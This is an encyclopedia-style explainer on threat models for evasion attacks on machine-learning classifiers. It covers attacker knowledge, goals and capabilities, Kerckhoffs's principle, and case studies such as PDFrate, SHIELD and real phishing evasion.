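# Attacker knowledge, goals and capabilities in evasion threat models

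## What an evasion threat model specifies

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained machine-learning classifier already in use misclassifies it. Spammers evaded mail filters by misspelling the words that gave them away, and researchers later fooled image-recognition neural networks with pixel changes too faint for people to notice. A threat model specifies what is assumed about the attacker: whether they know the classifier's internals, how much of the input they may alter, and which wrong answer they want. How well an attack or defense works depends on these assumptions. Several disputes over whether an attack had broken a defense depended on threat models that authors had left vague, omitted or changed along the way.

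### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier takes an input x and picks one of a fixed set of classes. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each color. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results converts the logits to probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i.

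Suppose a classifier has three classes and its input is an image of a cat. An attacker then changes the pixels, by no more than the rules allow, and the scores shift:

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 0.72 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| Dog | 3.0 | 0.27 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| Truck | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The attack has changed the prediction from cat to dog. A person still sees a cat, so the new prediction is an error. Whether the attack succeeded depends on the threat model, which may require more than an error and may rule out the method the attacker used to find it.

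An attacker who has the network's parameters (the numbers set during training) usually finds such a change by following the gradient. The attacker chooses a quantity to increase, here the dog logit minus the cat logit, which starts at −1.0. The gradient gives the rate at which this difference changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the difference, then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats. If a step takes the image too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region before continuing. In the example, the difference ends at +0.4, which puts dog ahead of cat because it is above zero.

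### Adversarial examples

The altered image is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the usual definition. Let x be a natural input with true label y, f the classifier, and D a measure of the distance between two inputs. Then x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where ε is the perturbation budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance), so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8.

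The bound is meant to keep the true label fixed. If the change is small enough, a cat remains a cat and any other output is an error. Distance is a rough proxy for whether the label stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, calls the norm ball, the set of inputs within ε of the original, "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Definitions also differ on which inputs count as adversarial. Some papers require that the classifier got x right, while others accept any x′ whose predicted class differs from that of x.

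An evasion attack leaves the trained classifier unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data to change what the classifier learns. A defense against one may not protect against the other. For example, adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training set, can make a classifier more robust around each input but leave a backdoor in the training data undetected.

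### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as the conditions under which a defense is meant to be secure, together with the precise guarantee the defense offers. They consider the threat model an integral part of the defense. A threat model typically covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any misclassification, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. With malware detectors, defenders usually worry much more about malicious programs that are classified as benign than about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious. But some attackers may want the second kind of error. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the hypothetical example of a merchant who wants an intrusion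 detector to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store.

An attacker may know everything about the model, including its parameters (white-box), nothing about its internals (black-box), or something in between. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule that security engineers call Kerckhoffs's principle.

Capabilities are what the attacker may do. A threat model has to limit them, because an unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the network's weights or replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. For image classifiers, the limit is normally the perturbation budget ε, sometimes with a cap on the number of queries the attacker may send to the model. A malware author has to keep the program's harmful behavior intact but doesn't need to keep the change small. Research on images also tends to assume, often implicitly, that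 the attacker sets the classifier's input features directly. That is reasonable for pixels, but a malware author edits a program, and other software then extracts the features from it. A set of features that would fool the detector may not correspond to any working program.

### Two measures of robustness

Once a threat model fixes the distance and the goal, robustness becomes a number that one can in principle compute. Carlini and colleagues give two versions. The first is the worst-case loss within a budget:

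E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse, and E is the average over inputs x with their labels y. For each input, the attacker picks the permitted x′ with the highest loss. With the common log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, the attack on the cat image raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.93. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of inputs on which an attacker can force an error, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

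The second measure is the average minimum distance:

E [ min D(x, x′) ], with the minimum over all x′ in A

The set A contains every input that counts as a success for the attacker. For an untargeted attack, these are all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and for an attack targeting class t, they are all x′ with f(x′) = t. The measure is how far the attacker must move the input to reach A, with no budget limiting that distance.

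Average minimum distance and accuracy at a fixed budget can rank classifiers differently. Suppose that, on five test images, an attacker needs distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 to fool classifier F, and a distance of 3 each time to fool classifier G. F has the larger average, 4 against 3, but an attacker with a budget of 2 defeats F on four of the five images and G on none. The median, which Carlini and colleagues mention as an alternative to the average, is higher for G. One remedy is to plot accuracy against a rising budget, which Biggio and Roli recommend in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade. They see minimum-distance attacks mainly as a way to study how sensitive a network is. For testing security, they think it more reasonable to assume an attacker who uses the permitted changes to make the error as confident as possible.

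For most networks, nobody can compute either quantity exactly, because that would mean searching every permitted x′. Evaluators instead run an attack and use the best result it finds, so any error makes the defense look more robust than it is. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, which makes the robust accuracy look too high. The closest adversarial example it finds may also be farther away than the true nearest one, which makes the minimum distance look too large.

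### Why a claim of robustness needs a threat model

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenses need threat models because scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict them. Without a threat model, they write, proposed defenses are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

The claim that a classifier is robust to adversarial examples cannot be tested unless the attacker's limits are specified in advance. If the attacker has no limits, the claim is false without any experiment, because the attacker can replace a cat photograph with a different picture. If the claim covers only "reasonable" attackers but does not define them, no result can count against it. When someone produces an altered cat photograph that the classifier labels "dog", the defender can reply that the change was too large, or that no real attacker would have had the model's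 parameters. Either reply may be fair, but without limits written down beforehand, a similar reply is available against every result.

A fully specified claim might be that a classifier still labels at least 60% of the test images correctly when an attacker who knows all its parameters changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. One attack within those limits that lowers accuracy to 50% refutes the claim.

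The argument applies even without a real adversary. Some researchers study evasion only to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, which random testing is unlikely to reveal. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A deliberate search is more likely to find it, but "worst case" has no meaning until someone defines the set of inputs to search.

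Biggio and Roli describe a case in which an accurate measurement misled researchers because the attack they tested was poorly suited to the classifier. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their detector of malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could conceive. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, the strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity itself made the detector robust. However, their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. A team that included both of them then evaded nonlinear classifiers with a gradient-based attack, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

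For the same reason, success rates from different threat models should not be ranked together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on machines acting in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates directly even when only the attackers' objectives differ.

### Where the three-part scheme came from

The vocabulary began with work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks along three axes, which were influence, specificity and security violation. Influence was causative if the attacker affected the training data and exploratory if not. Specificity ranged from targeted (aimed at one or a few inputs) to indiscriminate. The violation was one of integrity if hostile input got through, and of availability if errors became so frequent that the system was useless. The paper had no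 axis for the attacker's knowledge, but it discussed knowledge and assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues used the term "threat model" for a profile of the attackers' motivation and capabilities, and included knowledge among the capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third kind of violation.

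Knowledge got its own heading from a group at the University of Cagliari. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, remarked that earlier work had treated it only qualitatively, and broke it down into components such as the training data, the features and the parameters. The older axes moved under the other two headings, with violation and specificity describing the goal and influence describing part of the capability. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, applied the scheme to evasion. (Both papers are older than their online copies: the journal article on security evaluation came out in 2014 and the evasion paper in 2013.)

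The evasion paper expresses the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge as parts of an optimization problem. The classifier computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker's goal is to make g(x) as low as possible. Their capability is a constraint: the altered file must lie within a distance d_max of the original, and in a PDF the attacker can add content but not feasibly remove it. An attacker with perfect knowledge minimizes g itself, while one with limited knowledge minimizes an estimate of g from a surrogate classifier they train on similar data.

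"Causative" and "exploratory" attacks are now more commonly called poisoning and evasion attacks. "Targeted" referred to the choice of input in 2006, but in work on image classifiers it refers to the choice of wrong class. Biggio and Roli kept the older sense and introduced a separate term, error specificity, for the newer one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference taxonomy, AI 100-2, and plans to update it every year. In the March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They classify evasion as an integrity violation at deployment time. They also trace evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but this history is doubtful, because Barreno and colleagues describe that line of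 work as a study of malicious errors in training data, which would make it poisoning.

Researchers have never fully agreed on what belongs under each heading. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in systems that predict their environment, uses six dimensions and separates the attacker's access from their knowledge. The Cagliari papers list feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it returns for inputs the attacker chooses, under knowledge, while Vassilev and colleagues list query access under capabilities. Either choice works, provided that researchers proposing a defense state how many queries the attacker gets and what each query returns.

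## What the attacker may know: data, features, algorithm, parameters and defense

Most attackers know some parts of a classifier and have to guess the rest. To describe this, Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four components, written θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data (not the distance measure that Carlini and colleagues also call D), and X is the set of features the classifier takes as input. The third component, f, is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimizes during training, and w is the set of parameters that training produces. A hat marks a component that the attacker knows only partly or has to estimate, so D̂ is data the attacker has collected as a substitute for D.

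### What each component gives an attacker

Knowing the parameters usually helps the attacker most. An attacker who has them, and the architecture and features needed to use them, can run an exact copy of the model, follow its gradient to alter an input, and check that the altered input evades the model before submitting it. The training data then adds nothing, because a trained model's output depends only on the input and the parameters.

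An attacker who lacks the parameters w can train a surrogate model, and how closely it resembles the target depends on which other components they know. If they know the algorithm, they can train the same kind of model, such as a linear classifier or a neural network with a particular architecture, but this is of little use without data. With the original training data, they can fit the surrogate to the same examples as the target. That data also contains inputs that the target has learned to treat as harmless, which a malware author can imitate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that attacks built on a surrogate need only training data, which typically comes from public sources, and no queries or parameters.

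An attacker who knows the features knows which changes to an input the classifier can detect. For an image classifier, the features are normally the pixels, so the attacker knows them without inside information. A malware detector might instead use the number of fonts in a PDF or the system calls a program makes. An attacker who doesn't know which features the detector uses may waste effort on changes that affect none of them.

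### From perfect to zero knowledge

Biggio and Roli's standard cases follow from taking components away and asking what the attacker can put in their place:

| Case | What the attacker lacks | What they do instead | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Nothing | Attack the model itself | (D, X, f, w) |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | D and w | Collect similar data and train f on it, which gives ŵ | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
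| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey-box) | D, w and f | Train a different algorithm on the collected data | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Exact knowledge of any component | Guess the features as well | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) |

The surrogate-learner case also covers attackers who know the algorithm but find it too hard to optimize against directly.

In the last row every component has a hat, but none is missing. Biggio and Roli argue that "zero knowledge" is never really zero. An attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, which reveals something about the training data. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes affect the features. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behavior, so adding code that never executes leaves the detector's output unchanged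 and teaches the attacker nothing. Even an attacker who can only submit files and see the results therefore needs to know roughly what kind of features the detector uses.

Many attackers don't fit on the scale that the four cases suggest. Each of the four components can be known or estimated, which makes 16 combinations, though some, such as exact parameters for an unknown algorithm, make little sense. On these assumptions alone, an attacker with the real training data but the wrong architecture can't be ranked above or below one with the right architecture but substitute data. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) sorts the attacker's information into categories and draws a diagram for each to show which sets of assumptions can be ranked against each other.

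The color names are less reliable than the tuples. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses the same four components but calls (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) "black-box", while Biggio and Roli call it grey-box.

### Evading PDFrate with partial knowledge

Šrndić and Laskov present a simpler scheme in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. They separately rate the attacker's knowledge of the feature set (F), the training dataset (T) and the classifier algorithm with its settings (C) as high or low, which gives 2³ = 8 scenarios. The name of a scenario lists what the attacker knows well, so an attacker in FT knows the features and training data well, but not the algorithm. O stands for low knowledge of all three. Šrndić and Laskov count even incomplete knowledge as high if the attacker can use it to substantial advantage, though they acknowledge that this is not a strict criterion.

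Šrndić and Laskov tried the four scenarios that include F against PDFrate, an online service that rated PDF files for maliciousness. PDFrate used a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of its 1,000 trees that voted "malicious". It had 202 features, of which its developers had described 135. Šrndić and Laskov could both raise and lower 35 of these, and could only raise another 33, by inserting text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned. For example, adding the string "obj obj" raised PDFrate's count of objects by two without changing what the file did when opened.

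Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks. Mimicry copied the feature values of a harmless file onto a malicious one. For each malicious file, they tried 30 harmless ones and kept the version that best fooled a classifier of their own. The other attack followed the gradient of a surrogate, with an extra term that kept the result close to real harmless files. A random forest has no usable gradient, so the surrogate for this attack was a support vector machine, whose score changes smoothly. They prepared everything offline and sent PDFrate only the finished files.

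The experiment started with 100 malicious files, all but three of which PDFrate scored at 100%. With knowledge of the features alone, the gradient attack lowered the median score to about 33%, and mimicry lowered it to about 42%. Adding the classifier type brought the median for mimicry down to 37%, and adding the training data as well brought it to 28%. The lowest medians with the least and the most knowledge, 33% and 28%, came from different attacks. For mimicry alone, the extra knowledge lowered the median by about 14 points. With a threshold of 50%, PDFrate would have classified at least three-quarters of the files as harmless in every case except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone.

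The training data also helped the attackers predict whether an attack would work. When they trained their own random forest on substitute files, it gave the mimicry files a median score of about 18%, but PDFrate gave the same files a median of 37%. When they used the real training data, the medians were 29% and 28%.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features was the main factor in their success. However, they knew of no good way to attack without it, so they had no such scenario for comparison. Their results show that partial knowledge of the features can be enough, but not how much worse an attacker would do with none. PDFrate was also a fairly easy target, because its developers had published most of the features and did not periodically retrain the model, and one of its training sets was public.

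The study also shows a weakness in the θ notation, which uses a hat to mark a component as an estimate but does not indicate how good the estimate is. Even the best-informed attacker had only (D, X̂, f, ŵ), because a third of the features remained undisclosed and the attacker had to grow new trees. The attacker who knew only features had (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), which is the tuple for zero knowledge, despite having descriptions of 135 features.

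### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, replaced "high" and "low" with quantities that an experimenter can vary. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage:

- Features are the subset of the classifier's features that the attacker can read.
- The algorithm is the one the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the target's.
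- Instances are the labeled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage is the subset of features that the attacker can modify.

Leverage, the attacker's ability to modify features, is a capability rather than a kind of knowledge, but it is worth recording separately. Šrndić and Laskov could read 135 of PDFrate's features but directly modify only 68. Suciu and colleagues list questions to settle for each dimension before an experiment, including which features the defender could keep secret and whether the attacker can get their exact values. For leverage, they ask which features the attacker can modify and what side effects the changes have.

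They also use the four dimensions to audit published work. For an attack, they ask whether the paper specifies the attacker's limits along each dimension and whether it evaluates the attack along that dimension. An attack makes an implicit assumption if it depends on a dimension for which the paper sets no limits. For a defense, they ask whether it relies on secrecy along each dimension and whether it makes the attack harder along that dimension.

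The audit found implicit assumptions in well-known attacks. The fast gradient sign method, an early one-step attack, requires the attacker to know the model, see every pixel and be able to change every pixel, but the paper that introduced it does not state these requirements. Carlini and Wagner, who published a later attack, specify that the attacker knows the model. They also test whether their results carry over to other models, but leave the assumptions about pixels unstated. Suciu and colleagues mark the training data as irrelevant for both attacks, because the attacker already has the model.

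Some of these omissions are harmless, since few people would dispute that attackers can see the pixels of their own image. They matter more if the attacker does not know a camera's angle of view, or if a watermark prevents changes to part of the image. Suciu and colleagues simulated both situations with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used an attack called JSMA, which repeatedly alters the pixels that do most to push the classifier toward a chosen wrong class. They ran 100 attacks under each condition:

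| Limit on the attacker | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| Features: 32% hidden | 67% | 3% |
| Features: 62% hidden | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: half the neurons in the fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| Instances: 80% of the training set, plus similar images | 90–96% | 18–19% |
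| Leverage: can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

An attacker who tested only on their own model would have greatly overestimated the attack's success. When that model had one hidden layer fewer than the target, for example, the attack worked on it 99% of the time but fooled the target only 10% of the time.

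Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features did the most to reduce the attack's success. The table supports this, but it shows a more striking drop earlier, from 80% to 18%, for an attacker with the right architecture and 70% of the training data. This attacker also lacked the target's parameters and had to train their own network, which probably explains much of the drop. The leverage results may understate what an attacker could do, because Suciu and colleagues discarded the forbidden changes after the attack had chosen them. An attacker who planned around the limit might do better.

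The attacker lacked roughly a third of the features in both the PDFrate study and one of these experiments, yet the PDF attack worked and the digit attack almost never did. This is probably because the PDF attack pushed files far past the surrogate's decision boundary and only had to change the classifier's answer from malicious to harmless. JSMA makes a small change aimed at one specific wrong digit, so even minor differences between the surrogate and the target can make it fail.

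### Knowledge of the defense

None of these schemes lists the defense separately. An evaluator could treat it as part of f, but an attacker may know everything about a network and still not know that the defender filters its inputs or runs a detector alongside it.

Definitions of white-box access differ on whether they include knowledge of the defense. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists the architecture, parameters, dataset and training strategy, but does not mention the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, include the defense, but their attacker knows only the distribution of the random choices it makes while running, not the choices themselves. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) concerns poisoning rather than evasion. Its attacker knows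 the training data, features, model and objective, but is still classed as having "limited knowledge" because they don't know the defense.

The history of SHIELD, an image-classification defense based on JPEG compression, shows why this fifth component matters. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Shield* that compression discards details people can't see, which is where many attacks make their changes. SHIELD splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each block at a randomly chosen quality level. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at a different level, then vote on the answer. Against a one-step attack with a budget of 4 out of 255, accuracy was 18.4% for the undefended network and 59.3% for SHIELD.

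The attacker in these tests did not adapt to SHIELD. Das and colleagues called the attack grey-box when the attacker had every parameter of the undefended network but did not know about the defense. They called it black-box when the retrained networks replaced the original one, because the attacker had only the old parameters.

A year later, five of SHIELD's eight original authors and a colleague at Intel tested it against better-informed attackers. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) used 1,000 images and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. The attacker tried to make SHIELD predict the class with the lowest probability under the attacked model. An attack built specifically for SHIELD replaced JPEG compression with a smooth approximation that has a gradient, averaged the networks' logits instead of counting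 votes, and averaged over the four compression levels to handle the randomness.

All four of their threat models give the attacker the network architecture. They differ in the other components:

| Threat model | Parameters of SHIELD's networks | Defense and its settings | Targeted success | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | All four networks | Known | 64.3% | 1.7% |
| Weak grey-box | One to three networks | Known | Lower than white-box, and lowest with one network | 20.3% with one network |
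| Moderate grey-box | None | Known | 0% | 21.4% |
| Original SHIELD model (oblivious) | None | Unknown | 0% | 38.1% |

Without an attack, SHIELD classified 63.3% of the images correctly.

Without the parameters, knowing the defense helped the attacker cause more errors but not force a chosen answer. The attacker in the moderate grey-box model knows the defense but has to train surrogates because they lack the parameters. They score 0% on forcing the chosen answer, the same as the attacker who doesn't know the defense, so the fall from 64.3% to 0% doesn't show the value of knowing it. Accuracy, however, fell to 21.4% when the attacker knew about SHIELD, compared with 38.1% when they didn't. The attacker who knew used four surrogates trained on compressed images. With only one, accuracy fell to 30.3%, so about half of the difference came from combining several surrogates, which made sense only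 because the attacker knew how SHIELD worked.

The moderate grey-box attacker also didn't know that Das and colleagues had retrained all four of SHIELD's networks from the same pretrained network, which gave the networks similar parameters. This attacker trained surrogates from scratch. One who knew about the shared starting point could have used the same pretrained network and might have obtained closer copies.

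Cornelius also noticed that images that fooled his own version of SHIELD did not fool the released code. He traced this to a step that cropped each image to its center before classifying it. Such cropping is common in training, but evaluators usually turn it off. The defenders had overlooked this step in the original paper's attacks, and Cornelius and colleagues found that it had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. They left it out of their own tests.

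### Two meanings of "zero-knowledge"

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) also uses the terms perfect, limited and zero knowledge, but defines them by what the attacker knows about a detector, a component that tries to recognize and reject adversarial examples. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and the training procedure, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. The zero-knowledge attacker has the unprotected network and does not know that the detector exists.

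Carlini and Wagner's use of "zero knowledge" is incompatible with Biggio and Roli's. For Carlini and Wagner, an attacker who has every parameter of the network but is unaware of the detector has zero knowledge, whereas Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker has no exact knowledge of the network. An attacker who knows that a detector is in place but can only guess at the network's data, features and algorithm could have zero knowledge in Biggio and Roli's sense, but not in Carlini and Wagner's. "Oblivious" is a clearer term for an attacker who does not know about the defense.

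The two meanings also change what a good result shows. Carlini and Wagner treat the oblivious attacker as the weakest of their three and use it as a first check that any worthwhile detector should pass. One defense they tested, a digit classifier trained to put adversarial examples in an extra class, detected 98.5% of an oblivious attacker's attempts. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network with full knowledge of it, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than for the undefended network. Someone who took "zero-knowledge" in Biggio and Roli's sense could mistake the 98.5% for protection against any attacker without access to the model, including one who knows about the detector and trains a surrogate to get around it.

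## Kerckhoffs's principle and how much real attackers know

A detector that stops only oblivious attackers is useful only while attackers stay uninformed. Cryptographers concluded long ago that defenders should not count on attackers' ignorance. Researchers who test classifiers have mostly adopted the same rule, but many practitioners who run them doubt that it fits the attackers they face.

### The rule in cryptography and computer security

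In *La cryptographie militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Security then depends only on the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share and can change. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a reference page hosted by Tel Aviv University, quotes Claude Shannon's shorter version: "The enemy knows the system." Designers following the principle assume that the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

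In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea to computers and called it "open design". Under this principle, a protection mechanism should depend on attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, not on their ignorance of how it works, because keys and passwords are easier to protect.

### The case for applying it to classifiers

Carlini and colleagues think it is unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker cannot see the model. Engineers who build and maintain a defense have to know its design, and they change jobs. Researchers publish their designs. Some companies also ship the classifier to their users. For example, Google's phishing detector for Chrome runs on the user's computer, where an attacker can study it. The detector was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022.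 Miao and colleagues (2023) completely bypassed its image classifier.

Secrecy is also hard to measure. Guessing a random 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, but nobody can calculate how long an attacker will take to find out that a website compresses images before classifying them. Suppose a defense keeps 60% accuracy against attackers who don't know about it and 5% against those who do. If a share q of attackers know, average accuracy under attack is 60 − 55q percent. An evaluator can estimate both accuracies but can't measure q in a laboratory, and q will probably rise as more people use the defense.

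The argument for white-box testing in particular is that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one. An attacker who has the parameters can ignore them, so every attack open to a black-box attacker is also open to a white-box attacker with the same goal and the same limits. If B and W are the sets of attacks available to each, then B is contained in W, and

min accuracy over attacks in W ≤ min accuracy over attacks in B.

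A defense that keeps 50% accuracy against the best white-box attack keeps at least 50% against any black-box attack within the same limits. Accuracy against black-box attacks does not guarantee the same accuracy against white-box attacks. SHIELD, for example, was far more accurate against an attacker who lacked its parameters than against one who had them all.

This inequality holds for the best possible attacks, but evaluators run imperfect ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defense appears more robust to a strictly stronger attacker. If a white-box attack leaves accuracy at 60% and a transfer attack lowers it to 45%, accuracy under the best white-box attack is at most 45%. The white-box attack that was run probably got stuck at a point where no small step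 improves it.

### What a defender may keep secret

Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret, much as cryptographers allow a key. Generally, the defender must be able to replace the secret efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

One of their examples of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output. Take the cat image from the first section, with the same attack, and suppose the defender adds +0.7 to the cat logit, −0.4 to the dog logit and +1.1 to the truck logit:

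| Class | Secret vector | Clean image: network's logit | Clean image: returned score | Attacked image: network's logit | Attacked image: returned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Dog | −0.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Truck | +1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The old attack now fails because the returned score for cat is still the highest. But an attacker who has the network can compute the logits for the clean image, send that image to the defended system, and subtract the logits from the returned scores, which reveals the whole vector in a single query. The attacker then knows that the network's dog logit has to exceed its cat logit by more than 1.1, and can follow the same gradient as before, since adding a constant does not change it. Returning only the predicted class would slow the attacker down without protecting the secret. They could change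 the image little by little until the predicted class changes from cat to dog, and at that point the network's dog logit exceeds its cat logit by 1.1.

The fixed vector meets the first condition, since the defender can draw a new one at any time, but fails the second. Drawing a new vector for every query works better, because subtraction then reveals only a vector that the system will not use again. The attacker may know the distribution of the vectors, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, without knowing the next draw. The next draw is therefore a legitimate secret, but it may not be an effective one, because an attacker may be able to push the dog logit so far above the cat logit that few draws would change the prediction back to cat.

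A secret architecture or feature set fails the first condition, because replacing it requires designing and training another classifier. Defenses with a secret key are designed to meet both conditions.

### The case against the oblivious attacker

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for using the oblivious attacker, who runs the standard attacks unchanged, as a threat model. They call a defense's success against this attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" that in no way suggests the defense will resist other attacks. Researchers designed and tuned the existing attacks against earlier defenses, so a new defense may stop them by accident. For example, it may mask gradients, which makes them useless to the attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the failure of the standard attacks whether a classifier is robust or just happens to interfere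 with them.

Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in their 2017 tests of detectors, but only to expose the weakest defenses. They now regret not making that purpose explicit in the paper, and they discourage others from citing it to support the threat model.

A claim to stop oblivious attackers is still testable, and it may be useful for a short time. But attackers tend not to stay oblivious if the defense works. When their usual methods fail, they have a reason to suspect a new defense, and they can read about it once someone publishes it.

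### What attackers do to real detectors

The opposing case starts from how attackers behave. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a team from two universities and companies including Meta and Norton argues that most attackers guess (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The team searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

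They then looked at a commercial phishing detector that used several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most targeted domains, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the paper's authors reviewed these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. The rest looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

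The 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one each. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other material on 20, and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used such methods for decades to defeat software that reads text from images. These methods don't require knowing the detector's parameters, or even that it is a neural network.

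Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker made a page. In their 2023 slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. The study was therefore least likely to find the kind of attacker Biggio and Roli recommend assuming, who makes the detector's error as confident as possible.

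Later work fills some of that gap. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer. Some of the linked pages used bot detection or browser fingerprinting, which can keep a security company's crawler from seeing the phishing page. This evades the system without changing how the classifier would label the page. The data still exclude messages that also fooled the employees.

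Real attackers often have to get past much more than one classifier. Facebook's spam defense has four layers, which check whether an action is automated, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, whether it behaves like a normal user, and whether the content breaks the rules. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are used mostly in the last layer. Blocked spammers typically can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses for reasons outside their control. The first layer also blocks the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

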